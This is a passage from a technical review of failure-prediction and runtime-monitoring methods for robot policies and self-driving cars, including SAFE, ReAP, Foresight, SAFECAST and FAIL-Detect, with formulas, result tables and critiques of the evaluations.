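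A second version adds a camera model and averages the two models' predicted probabilities. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, found that the camera model recognizes difficult places, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance, while the state model detects sudden braking or swerving just before the disengagement. On 14 hours of automated driving, the combined system predicted disengagements seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a 20% false-alarm rate. That is slightly longer than the six seconds that Zhang's thesis on SafeDAgger allows for a human to intervene.

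A 20% false-alarm rate would be far too high on the road, though. If a car needed help once an hour and the monitor judged each 10-second stretch of driving, it would raise about 72 false alarms for every real disengagement. Disengagements probably made up a much larger share of the test data. *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a statement by the researchers' university, TUM, says the study analyzed around 2,500 takeovers. In 14 hours of continuous driving, that would be one every 20 seconds, so the 14 hours are more likely a selection of short sequences.

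The accuracy figure doesn't separate familiar roads from unfamiliar ones. TUM acknowledges that the system can predict a problem only if it has encountered similar situations before. To address this, TUM proposes pooling data from the whole fleet so that each car can learn from every other car's takeovers.

*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021) trained a network to predict failures from the car's planned path, using more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of BMW test drives. The network beat earlier predictors that use similarly compact data by more than 3% in a ROC analysis. The planned path helps because, unlike the current camera image, it shows what the car is about to do.

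### Steering away from predicted takeovers

If a model can predict which actions lead to a disengagement, a robot can avoid those actions. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used such a model to drive a small wheeled robot along sidewalks. A person followed with a remote control and disengaged the robot when it hit something, entered the street or entered a driveway, or was about to do one of these. There were 1,926 disengagements in 17.4 kilometers of driving, or about one every 9 meters.

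The network receives the current camera image and a sequence of H future steering commands, a₁ to a_H, spaced half a meter apart. For each step h, it outputs a probability d_h that the robot will be disengaged. The robot then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost,

C = Σ ( d_h + α ‖a_h − g‖² )

where g is the desired heading and α is the weight given to following it. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to zero and the robot simply avoided disengagements. At each step, it samples 8,192 candidate sequences, uses the predicted costs of all of them to update its plan, executes the first command and plans again.

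LaND drove an average of 87.5 meters between disengagements on 2.3 kilometers of sidewalk that were not in the training data. Behavior cloning averaged 13.4 meters and a reinforcement-learning method averaged 2.0. LaND's predictions therefore carried over to new sidewalks, at least well enough to choose between actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to behavior cloning, because much of the shared training data came from the robot's own imperfect driving, and Kahn and colleagues removed only the last 2 meters before each disengagement.

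Training on more local data improved LaND's driving. On another 1.3 kilometers of new sidewalk, LaND averaged 101.2 meters between disengagements. After training on data from that drive, it averaged 218.3 meters on the same stretch.

LaND has no alarm, and Kahn and colleagues did not measure how accurately it predicts individual disengagements. They note that someone still has to watch the robot all the time, and suggest that future versions could request supervision when uncertain.

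### What a takeover does not reveal

A takeover shows that someone decided to intervene, but that decision can be mistaken. *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) reports that people told to stop a robot before it fails often do so too early or too late. They may stop an attempt that would have succeeded because the robot moves in an unfamiliar, non-human way, or the situation may become dangerous too quickly for them to react. A safety driver may also take over for comfort, for example because the car is crawling behind a bus.

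Once a human takes over, nobody can see whether the policy would have failed. Suppose a driver takes over 100 times, and the policy would have failed in only 60 of those cases. A predictor that forecast all 100 takeovers would look perfect, although 40 of its alarms were unnecessary. Failures that the driver noticed too late may be missing from the takeover records.

LaND's training relies on the strong assumption that, by the time of a disengagement, no action could have rescued the robot. When a recorded sequence ends in a disengagement, Kahn and colleagues fill the remaining steps with random steering commands and label them all as disengaged. The assumption is reasonable after a collision, but less so if the person stepped in early and a sharp turn would have kept the robot on the sidewalk.

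Labels can become even less reliable once the alarm is in use. A driver who hears a warning may take over because of it, and the warning would count as correct in the next round of training. In a simulator, researchers can avoid this by saving the state at the moment of takeover and letting the policy continue from there. On a real robot, they can let an attempt run to its end when failure would do little harm.

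### Estimating the chance of success

Gokmen and colleagues had a robot try to open latched doors in an office, and a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure when it ended. They collected about 9,000 of these attempts over several months, using more than 100 versions of the policy in over 50 meeting rooms.

They trained the policy together with a value estimate, a score for how well an attempt is likely to end. The training target for a state is

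G = γ^Δ × r

where r is +1 for a successful rollout and −1 for a failed one, Δ is the distance to the end of the rollout, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a state 100 steps before a failure would have a target of −0.37, and one 10 steps before it −0.90. Similar states occur in both successful and failed rollouts, so the network learns roughly their average. An ordinary early state gets a value near zero, and one in which the robot's elbow is about to hit the door frame gets a clearly negative value.

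Δ can be measured in time, but the best version used the total change in the image's pixels. When a robot is stuck, many frames look almost the same. A time-based target requires a different value for each of them, while a pixel-based target gives them similar values.

The robot stops and asks for help if the value stays at or below −0.15 for 20 frames (two seconds). On more than 2,000 held-out rollouts, this rule caught 81% of failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. An ordinary classifier that gave every frame of a failed rollout the same label caught 74%, and 73% of its alarms were correct.

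Gokmen and colleagues also state that the robot asked for help unnecessarily in 14% of successful attempts. This seems to be a mistake, since 14% is the share of alarms that were false. Their accuracy figures imply that about a third of the test rollouts failed and that only about 7% of the successful ones triggered an alarm. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about two-thirds of alarms would be correct for a policy that succeeds 85% of the time, like the one they describe.

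These results may be slightly optimistic, because Gokmen and colleagues chose the alarm settings using the same held-out rollouts. They also report no separate test in new rooms. The value estimate learned from older policies that failed more often, so when the policy improves, the estimate will tend to be too pessimistic, which could cause unnecessary requests for help.

Gokmen and colleagues also consider novelty a poor proxy for failure, but they did not test a novelty detector on the doors.

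### Imagining what happens next

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) again uses human interventions as labels, and combines a failure predictor with a novelty detector. The monitor evaluates states the robot has not yet reached. To predict them, it uses a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next embedding from recent embeddings and the current action. The policy takes the same embeddings as input, so the two networks can alternate to simulate an attempt without generating images.

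At each step, the monitor works as follows:

1. It converts the camera images and joint readings into an embedding.
2. The policy and the dynamics model simulate 200 possible futures, each 10 steps long. They differ because the dynamics model includes a random component.
3. The novelty check measures the distance from the imagined states to the nearest states in the expert demonstrations. If the average distance exceeds 0.06, the robot calls a person.
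4. If the state passes this check, a classifier estimates the probability of failure in each imagined future. The monitor marks the current state as risky if the average exceeds 0.6.
5. The robot calls a person if at least 5 of the last 10 states were risky.

The person then watches and decides whether to intervene. The states just before an intervention become the failure examples for the next round of training. The classifier also learns to recognize normal operation and the interventions themselves. Liu and colleagues treat interventions as a separate class because they often occur in states that resemble failures, and found that this improved accuracy.

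This design needs no completed failures, which matters when failures are dangerous. ThriftyDAgger's risk score, by contrast, is trained on attempts that the robot is allowed to fail. But if neither check alerts the person, a mistake can go unobserved and produce no label. To get enough labels at the start, Liu and colleagues had a person watch the whole first round.

The comparison between the monitor and ThriftyDAgger ran for three rounds, with the number of interventions kept similar. The table shows success rates in the last round, with human help included. It also shows the overlap with human judgment in a separate test, measured as the number of time steps flagged by both the monitor and a person, divided by the number flagged by either.

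| Task | Success, Liu and colleagues | Success, ThriftyDAgger | Overlap, Liu and colleagues | Overlap, ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% | 0.279 | 0.153 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | 0.255 | 0.197 |

Success rates were higher with the new monitor, although the fully supervised first round may have given it better training data. The overlap scores are harder to interpret because they measure agreement with human interventions, which the classifier was trained to predict, and because only one person took part per task. Even so, the overlap never reached a third.

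Liu and colleagues also tested the novelty check and the failure classifier separately, with the same policy on the two simulated tasks. The full monitor led to more successes than either part alone. In their examples, the novelty check caught broadly unfamiliar states, while the classifier caught small errors at critical moments in familiar ones, so the two signals may complement each other. However, a monitor with two triggers may call a person more often, so some of its advantage could come from extra help unless the number of calls is held equal.

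### Scoring an action before the robot executes it

Many newer policies output several actions at once, so a monitor can examine a plan before the robot carries it out. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to do this. A detector converts the current camera images into a compact embedding and gives it a risk score. A predictor takes that embedding and the proposed actions, and estimates what the embedding will be after the robot executes them, usually 10 steps later. The detector's final layer scores this predicted embedding too. The monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

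ReAP learns from the outcomes of whole rollouts, not from takeovers. Its training target is 0 at every step of a successful rollout and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. This steady rise may partly teach the network to tell how much time has passed.

The main test measure is time-weighted accuracy. It works like balanced accuracy, but a detected failure earns less credit the later the alarm comes. ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy in all four simulated settings but the highest balanced accuracy in only one, so much of its advantage comes from earlier alarms.

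Liu, Qing and colleagues also tested generalization to new tasks with OpenVLA, training the monitors on seven of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and testing them on the other three. SAFE, one of the competing methods, predicts failures from the policy's internal features. Random network distillation and Römer and colleagues' detector train only on successes.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, seen tasks | Balanced accuracy, unseen tasks | Time-weighted, seen tasks | Time-weighted, unseen tasks |
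|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.770 | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.568 |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.622 | 0.537 |
| Random network distillation | 0.715 | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.552 |
| Römer and colleagues' detector | 0.808 | 0.600 | 0.559 | 0.548 |

On seen tasks, ReAP's time-weighted accuracy was 0.117 higher than that of random network distillation. On unseen tasks, the lead fell to 0.016, much less than the variation between ReAP's own training runs (a standard deviation of 0.064). Most of the benefit of the failure labels therefore disappeared on new tasks, even though Liu, Qing and colleagues helped the monitors by setting their thresholds with other rollouts of the same three tasks. The seen and unseen scores cover different sets of tasks, so the exact size of each drop means little.

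How much ReAP gains from looking ahead is less clear. With OpenVLA on the seen tasks, the detector alone had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.671, and the predictor alone 0.683. When Liu, Qing and colleagues retrained the predictor with all actions set to zero, its accuracy fell to 0.520, which they take as evidence that the actions matter. But a predictor without useful actions could have reached about 0.67 by reproducing the detector's score, so the drop probably reflects a problem in training that version. In a better test, giving the trained predictor actions from a different rollout of the same task lowered its accuracy to 0.618. The predictor clearly uses the actions, but they make it only slightly more accurate than the detector.

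The timing of the alarms also supports this. Liu, Qing and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when the failure began in each failed rollout. With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came an average of 8.1% of the rollout, or about 43 steps, before the estimated onset. The predictor's horizon is only one step for this policy, because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time. So the early alarms must come mostly from something already in the current images, unless the onset estimates are late.

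Combining two alarms also raises the false-alarm rate. In one OpenVLA test, each network had a target false-alarm rate of 15%, but the combined monitor wrongly flagged 21 of 75 successes, or 28%. It caught 62 of 75 failures, including 17 that only the predictor caught and 4 that only the detector caught.

On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. It was the best or tied for best on all three. Each task had only 40 test rollouts and a separately trained monitor.

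### World models and long tasks

In a task with many stages, a single image can be ambiguous. A cup standing on the table is normal before the robot tries to grasp it, but suggests a missed grasp afterwards. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore use the history of the whole attempt. They start from V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change). Its image encoder was already trained on internet video, and they use robot rollouts to train the part that predicts the effects of actions. For each chunk of actions, the model predicts an embedding of the future scene. A second network then processes all the predicted embeddings so far and outputs the risk of failure.

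Foresight also learns only from final outcomes. The table compares the ROC-AUC of Foresight, the better version of SAFE, and a novelty detector based on random network distillation.

| Benchmark | Average steps in a successful rollout | Foresight | SAFE | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

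The LIBERO-10 scores are less impressive than they look, because the policy's success rate ranged from 2% to 100% across tasks. A predictor that only identified the task and returned its average failure rate would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.86. This shortcut doesn't work on the four BEHAVIOR-1K household tasks, because Zhang and colleagues collected 50 successes and 50 failures for each. Both failure predictors clearly beat the novelty detector on those tasks, which is better evidence that failure labels help.

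But Zhang and colleagues shuffled all rollouts before splitting them, so every task appears in both training and test data. They did test whether Foresight transfers to a different policy, and the results depended strongly on which policy the monitor was trained on. On a real robot arm, a monitor trained on rollouts of π0.5, a VLA, had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 when applied to ACT, a smaller imitation-learning policy. A monitor trained on ACT and applied to π0.5 had a ROC-AUC of only 0.56. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from its mistakes. When it misses a toy lion, for example, it may pick up the banana before returning for the lion. ACT tends to fail after such a miss, so a monitor trained on its rollouts may misclassify the recovery as a failure.

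## SAFE: a failure predictor that reads a robot model's internal features

Most of the predictors so far learn to monitor a policy on particular tasks. That is impractical for a VLA, because users can give it new instructions, and nobody can collect failures for every possible instruction. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a single predictor, SAFE, on several tasks and tested it on others. Its only input is the policy's embeddings. Liu, Qing and colleagues and the Foresight researchers later compared their own predictors with SAFE.

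### Failures from different tasks in one region

The idea for SAFE came from a map of embeddings that Gu and colleagues recorded while π0-FAST, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, attempted the LIBERO-10 tasks. They made the map with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that similar ones tend to lie close together. Although t-SNE doesn't use outcome labels, embeddings from failing rollouts gathered in one region of the map, whatever the task, and those from successful rollouts stayed outside it. In one example, the embeddings entered this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot.

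If failures look alike across tasks, a predictor could learn to recognize them from a few tasks and then detect them in others. But when π0-FAST failed on these tasks, its actions mostly became unstable, and the arm moved into odd positions and out of the camera's view. Images without the arm could produce similar embeddings in every task, which would explain the zone even if the policy represents nothing about success or failure.

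The pattern was also weaker for OpenVLA, which tended to freeze or shake in the middle of a task. Its failures formed many small clusters instead of one zone. On a real robot, the map showed no clear separation. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were too diverse for their failures to have a common meaning. *ActProbe* (2026), whose predictor uses the policy's actions instead of its embeddings, offers another explanation. It argues that embeddings mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behavior, and that a small network struggles to separate the two, which limits transfer between tasks.

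### Two small predictors

SAFE takes activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into actions. A VLA produces several such vectors at each step, for example one for each output token. Gu and colleagues reduce them to a single embedding, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last one, and choose whichever method works best on held-out rollouts of the seen tasks.

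They tried two predictors. SAFE-MLP is a two-layer network that gives each embedding a score p between 0 and 1. The failure score at step t is the running sum

s_t = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t

and the training loss is

L = Σ (failed rollouts) Σ_t (t − s_t) + Σ (successful rollouts) Σ_t s_t

The sum can't exceed t after t steps, so the loss pushes every p towards 1 in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones.

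SAFE-LSTM is a recurrent network that updates an internal memory at each step, so it can account for the order of events. It directly outputs a score s_t between 0 and 1. Its loss is cross-entropy, as in SafeDAgger's classifier, summed over every step with the rollout's outcome as the label.

The two losses treat ambiguous embeddings differently. Suppose an embedding occurs equally early in all rollouts, 60% of which fail. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score is 0.6, whereas SAFE-MLP's loss is lowest when p is 1, because that loss is linear in p and so reaches its minimum at the extreme that matches the more common outcome.

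Both predictors are small to limit overfitting. They train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each of the policy's decisions.

Training requires only one label per rollout, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. But as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) notes, every step of a failed rollout then counts as a failure, even the steps before anything went wrong. If the robot drops a pot at step 200, the 199 normal steps before it are also labeled "failed".

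SAFE-MLP's loss gives the most weight to early steps. Each step's score, p, is included in the running sum at that step and every later one, so in a 100-step rollout the first score counts 100 times and the last counts once. This rewards early prediction, but early steps are the least likely to show signs of a mistake. The running sum also tends to grow with time, and a later audit of SAFE examined how much of the score is explained by elapsed time.

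### A threshold that changes over time

A constant threshold suits a running sum badly. It has to be higher than the sums that successful rollouts normally reach at the end, so an unusually fast rise near the beginning may not trigger an alarm until much later. Gu and colleagues use a conformal band whose upper limit changes from step to step:

upper_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the mean score of successful calibration rollouts at step t, and h_t is the width of the band, which is larger at steps where those scores vary more. Suppose the mean is 10 at step 50 and 40 at step 200, with widths of 8 and 20, so the limits are 18 and 60. A score of 25 would trigger an alarm at step 50 but not at step 200, where it is below the mean.

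Gu and colleagues set the band's width so that a new successful rollout stays below the limit at every step with probability 1 − α, where α is the target false-alarm rate. Like the constant conformal threshold, the band relies on the assumption that whole rollouts are exchangeable. They calibrated it on seen tasks and applied it to unseen ones, which can break that assumption. In the one split of tasks they plotted, SAFE's false-alarm rate on unseen tasks was close to the target in two of five settings and above it in the other three.

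### Tests on held-out tasks

Gu and colleagues tested three policies on LIBERO-10. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of rollouts and π0-FAST in 60.2%. π0, a related model that generates actions by gradually turning random noise into a movement, succeeded in 85.2%. Each task had 50 rollouts. In each of three repetitions, they picked three of the ten tasks at random as unseen tasks and trained on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven. They used the remaining 40% to choose settings and measure performance on seen tasks.

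In LIBERO, a rollout ends when the robot succeeds or when time runs out, so failed rollouts always last the longest. A predictor that only counted steps would detect failures perfectly. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues compared scores only up to the length of each task's shortest rollout.

A fourth setting used SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot scenes, and another researcher's reproduction of π0. Each of the two robot types had four tasks, one of which was held out.

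The table shows the ROC-AUC for the main methods. LogpZO is a novelty detector that estimates how common an embedding is. STAC measures whether successive action plans agree where they overlap. It needs plans of several steps, so it doesn't work with OpenVLA, and its averages cover only three settings. Gripper variance measures how much the gripper commands differ when the policy generates ten actions from the same input.

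| Method | Seen, average | Unseen, average | Unseen: OpenVLA, LIBERO | Unseen: π0-FAST, LIBERO | Unseen: π0, LIBERO | Unseen: π0 copy, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.801 |
| Cosine nearest neighbours | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.703 | 0.713 |
| LogpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.529 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.747 |
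| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.589 | 0.838 | 0.743 | 0.528 |
| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.469 | 0.816 | 0.694 | 0.659 |
| Gripper variance | 0.713 | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.693 |
| STAC | 0.635 | 0.651 | – | 0.853 | 0.479 | 0.622 |

SAFE-MLP matched the nearest-neighbour method on seen tasks and scored an average of 0.041 higher on unseen tasks. This suggests that what the trained network learned transfers better to new tasks than the distances used by the nearest-neighbour method.

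But SAFE-MLP was the best method in only two of the four settings, OpenVLA and SimplerEnv, and SimplerEnv contributes 0.034 of the 0.041. Methods based on the consistency of actions came first in the other two. STAC narrowly led SAFE-LSTM and nearest neighbours for π0-FAST, and gripper variance led for π0. The unseen score for SimplerEnv also depends on a single held-out task per robot type in each repetition. The standard deviation of that score across the three repetitions was 0.08 for SAFE-MLP, 0.12 for nearest neighbours and 0.32 for Mahalanobis distance.

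Methods that sample several actions slow the policy down, though. Generating ten actions instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST about 2.2 times slower. STAC originally used 256 sampled actions, so results with ten may understate how well it can work.

The LIBERO policies had already been fine-tuned on this benchmark, so the three held-out tasks were new to the failure predictor but not to the policies. A policy's embeddings may be more orderly on tasks it was trained on.

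In the harder real-robot test, a π0-FAST model ran on a Franka arm without further training for the 13 tasks, which included closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and placing a lid on a pot. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, so a predictor couldn't gain anything by merely recognizing the task. They held out three tasks at a time. SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC was 0.868 on seen tasks but only 0.642 on unseen ones. The best distance method fell from 0.804 to 0.603, and random network distillation from 0.620 to 0.458. SAFE-MLP was still the best method, but it lost most of its advantage over chance on unseen tasks.

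### Alarms before anything has gone wrong

Gu and colleagues also had people watch recordings of the failed rollouts and mark when they would have taken over. SAFE-MLP often raised an alarm before that moment. After the first time step, it had predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures in LIBERO.

The robot has barely moved by then, so the score can depend only on the instruction, the starting scene and the policy's first plan. The score may reflect that some starting positions are harder than others, but SAFE-MLP may also have learned which kinds of task usually fail. Its loss gives heavy weight to early steps, which would encourage this. Such an alarm could help someone decide whether to let the robot try a task, but it doesn't detect a mistake in progress.

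The scores also respond to events. In two examples from unseen tasks, the robot missed its grasp and carried on as if it were holding the object, and SAFE-LSTM's score then rose above the band. On the real robot, SAFE-MLP raised alarms after the policy froze or an object slipped out of the gripper.

### Baselines that also learned from failures

It would be easy to read the table as a contest between failure prediction and novelty detection, which SAFE won. However, Gu and colleagues gave the failed rollouts to the distance and novelty methods as well. For the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour methods, the score for an embedding e is

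s = d(e, successes) − d(e, failures)

where d is the distance to a set of recorded embeddings. An embedding scores high if it is far from past successes and close to past failures. For random network distillation and logpZO, they trained one model on successes and another on failures, and subtracted the second score from the first. With these changes, the methods no longer meet the definition of a novelty detector. The table therefore compares different ways of using failure data. The June 2025 preprint, including its appendix, reports no versions of these methods trained on successes alone.

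It is hard to guess how such versions would have done. In a new task, every embedding may be far from the recorded successes, even when the robot is doing well. Subtracting the distance to past failures can cancel out this general unfamiliarity, which should help. But if the new task's failures don't resemble the recorded ones, subtracting that distance mostly adds noise.

Some evidence suggests that the change harmed random network distillation. With OpenVLA, its ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was 0.469, slightly worse than chance. In Liu, Qing and colleagues' later test of OpenVLA on unseen tasks, a version of random network distillation trained only on successes did about as well as the simpler version of SAFE. The two studies used different measures, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that SAFE's advantage over a pure novelty detector could be much smaller than it appears in the table.

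The consistency methods are the closest the table has to rivals that don't learn from failures, although Gu and colleagues used labelled rollouts to choose some of the methods' hyperparameters. A version of STAC that needs only one action plan per step averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.737 on unseen tasks in the three settings where it works, compared with 0.795 for SAFE-MLP. This favors using failure labels, but it doesn't compare them with novelty detection, because STAC measures how inconsistent the robot's actions are.

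Gu and colleagues have released their real-robot rollouts, so anyone could now run the missing comparison. The release includes a set from OpenVLA on a second robot arm that the preprint doesn't cover.

### SAFECAST: training on altered versions of the same task

SAFE's band depends on calibration rollouts that resemble the robot's later ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to improve the match by adding contrast sets, which are rollouts under small, deliberate changes. They put an extra object on the table or reword the instruction, for example from "pick up" to "grab", and run the policy again. For training, they reject reruns in which the arm's path is nearly the same as in a rollout they already have. They add the remaining rollouts to the original ones to train the predictor and calibrate the band.

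In simulation, they trained on LIBERO-Spatial, whose tasks all involve moving a black bowl to a plate, and tested on 2,406 rollouts from LIBERO-Plus, which alters the conditions. They also tested π0 and π0-FAST on a real Franka arm. The table compares SAFE and SAFECAST with an alarm that always goes off, using F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The two predictors' scores are averages over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

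| Setting | Constant alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| π0, real | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. But for π0 on the real robot, both did worse than the constant alarm, which did well because most rollouts failed. Even at the best threshold tested, SAFECAST reached only 0.665.

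Rajaprakash and colleagues also report higher ROC-AUC in all four settings, and the gain is statistically significant in three. These figures are not comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, because Rajaprakash's group calculates the area from the hit and false-alarm rates at a limited set of conformal thresholds. A constant alarm scores 0 on this measure, compared with 0.5 on an ordinary ROC-AUC.

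Some of the improvement could come from having more rollouts. However, when Rajaprakash and colleagues also added new lighting, table colors, passive-voice instructions and other changes, the results were generally worse than with extra objects and rewordings alone, so the choice of changes seems to matter.

SAFECAST provides little evidence about transfer to new tasks. The contrast sets in simulation keep the goal the same. The real-robot tests included some new tasks, but Rajaprakash and colleagues do not report those results separately from tests with clutter, different lighting or new objects. They caution that the predictor may do badly under changes that the contrast sets don't cover.

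Rajaprakash and colleagues ran a more relevant test, moving a predictor from simulation to the real robot. They trained it entirely on simulated rollouts of π0 moving bowls, then calibrated it with real rollouts of tasks such as putting a cube in a bowl. Its F1 was 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a predictor trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real rollouts. Some of what it learned in simulation apparently transferred to different objects and a different camera image, but it still scored worse than always predicting failure.

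### Breaking the prediction into interpretable features

Neither study shows what the predictors respond to. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, investigated this in October 2026 with a sparse autoencoder. Individual activations in a network usually take part in representing many things at once, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations h as a combination of a few learned features:

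a = TopK( ReLU( W(h − b) + c ) )

h ≈ Va + b

W, V, b and c are learned. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. Rogers and colleagues used 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at a time.

They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10 and held out 95 rollouts. A simple classifier predicted the outcome from the last 40 steps of activations. Its ROC-AUC over single time steps was 0.80 with the original activations and 0.81 with the sparse features, so converting the activations to sparse features lost almost none of the predictive information.

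As with Foresight on LIBERO-10, part of this score may come from recognizing the task. The training and held-out rollouts come from the same ten tasks, and OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% across them. At these rates, predicting failure from the task alone would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.70 over whole rollouts. The classifier scored 0.68 on the first 80 steps. Rogers and colleagues compared it with always guessing the more common outcome, which doesn't rule out that it relied on recognizing the task.

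The activations also come from the policy's first layer, averaged over the parts that represent the image. The policy has done little processing by then, so the classifier may rely mainly on what the camera shows. The result is therefore weak evidence that a VLA internally represents that it will fail.

Rogers and colleagues test more strictly whether an alarm comes early enough. They restored saved simulator states from failed rollouts and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the earliest tested state after which the estimated chance of success never exceeds 10%. With only four attempts per state, this means that none succeeded. An alarm counts as useful only if it comes before this point.

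| Alarm threshold | Successes that trigger an alarm | Failures with a useful alarm | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

None of these settings works very well. At the middle threshold, the robot would interrupt a quarter of its successful attempts and still miss the chance to prevent almost half of its failures. The estimates are also rough, because a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time from a given state would still fail four times in a row in 32% of cases, and attempts that start late may fail only because time runs out.

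For each feature, Rogers and colleagues looked at the 30 rollouts in which it was most active. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 failed, and they came from four different tasks. The feature tended to be active when the robot barely moved while close to the object it was supposed to move. A stalled arm is a plausible sign of trouble in many tasks, so a feature like this could transfer to new ones.

Most of the other features look less general. Of the five most strongly linked to failure, three had all their top rollouts in the same task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA fails 88% of the time on that task, so any feature that merely detected the task would seem to predict failure. Even feature 480 has no fixed meaning. In a task where the robot put a mug in a microwave, an automatic description linked the feature to moving the mug towards the open door, which is normal progress. Rogers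 and colleagues did not test the classifier on tasks left out of its training, so it is unknown whether the features shared between tasks are enough to predict failure in a new one.

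## FIPER and other detectors trained without failures

Training SAFE or its successors requires failed rollouts. Several research groups have built detectors using only successful rollouts, and these are the strongest alternatives to failure prediction.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, give two reasons for training detectors without failures. Collecting and labeling failures is slow, expensive and sometimes infeasible. A classifier trained on some kinds of failure may also miss others. In their example, a single policy for putting a square part on a peg failed in different rollouts by never picking the part up, dropping it early or late, or leaving it tilted on the peg.

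The first reason is hard to dispute for robots that could hurt someone. The second is an empirical claim that Xu and colleagues did not test, because they trained no failure classifier for comparison. Gu and colleagues' results with SAFE support it only partly, since SAFE was less accurate on unseen tasks but still better than chance.

### How logpZO scores an observation

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, computes a score at each step and compares it with a conformal band like SAFE's. They tried nine scores, and the best overall was a new one called logpZO. It measures how common the current observation is among those in successful demonstrations:

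1. Before deployment, a network learns a continuous transformation between random noise and the observations in the demonstrations.
2. During a rollout, the detector starts from the current observation, which combines image features with readings of the robot's own state, and runs the transformation to the noise end. The result is a vector Z.
3. The score is ‖Z‖², the squared length of Z.

For a familiar observation, Z should look like a draw from a standard normal distribution, whose density is

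p(Z) = C exp(−‖Z‖² / 2)

A high score therefore means that the observation is improbable. If Z has 100 components, familiar observations score about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a score of 200 would be extremely unusual. The same network could estimate the density of the observation itself, but that requires adding up how much the transformation stretches or compresses space along the way, which is hard to estimate when there are many dimensions.

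Xu and colleagues tested the nine scores on four simulated tasks, each under normal conditions and with the camera raised 10 centimeters partway through the rollout. With two measures of accuracy, this gave 16 comparisons, and logpZO came first in 10. The best score in each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.75 in simulation and 0.74 on a real robot. A user can't know in advance which score will be best, so any single detector would do somewhat worse than these averages.

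The thresholds came from successful rollouts under normal conditions, and they still worked after the simulated camera moved. They worked much worse on the real robot, which folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green cloth after training with white and gray ones. Some detectors then flagged all the successful rollouts as failures.

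Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating with successes from the new conditions, but a robot that has just arrived somewhere new doesn't have any. They also suggest that the flagged successes, which were often slow or jerky, should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot working near people, but the flags are false alarms for a user who only wants the towel folded.

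### FIPER's two scores

Römer and colleagues designed FIPER for situations that are new to the policy but that it can still handle. It combines a novelty score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about what to do, and raises an alarm only when both are high.

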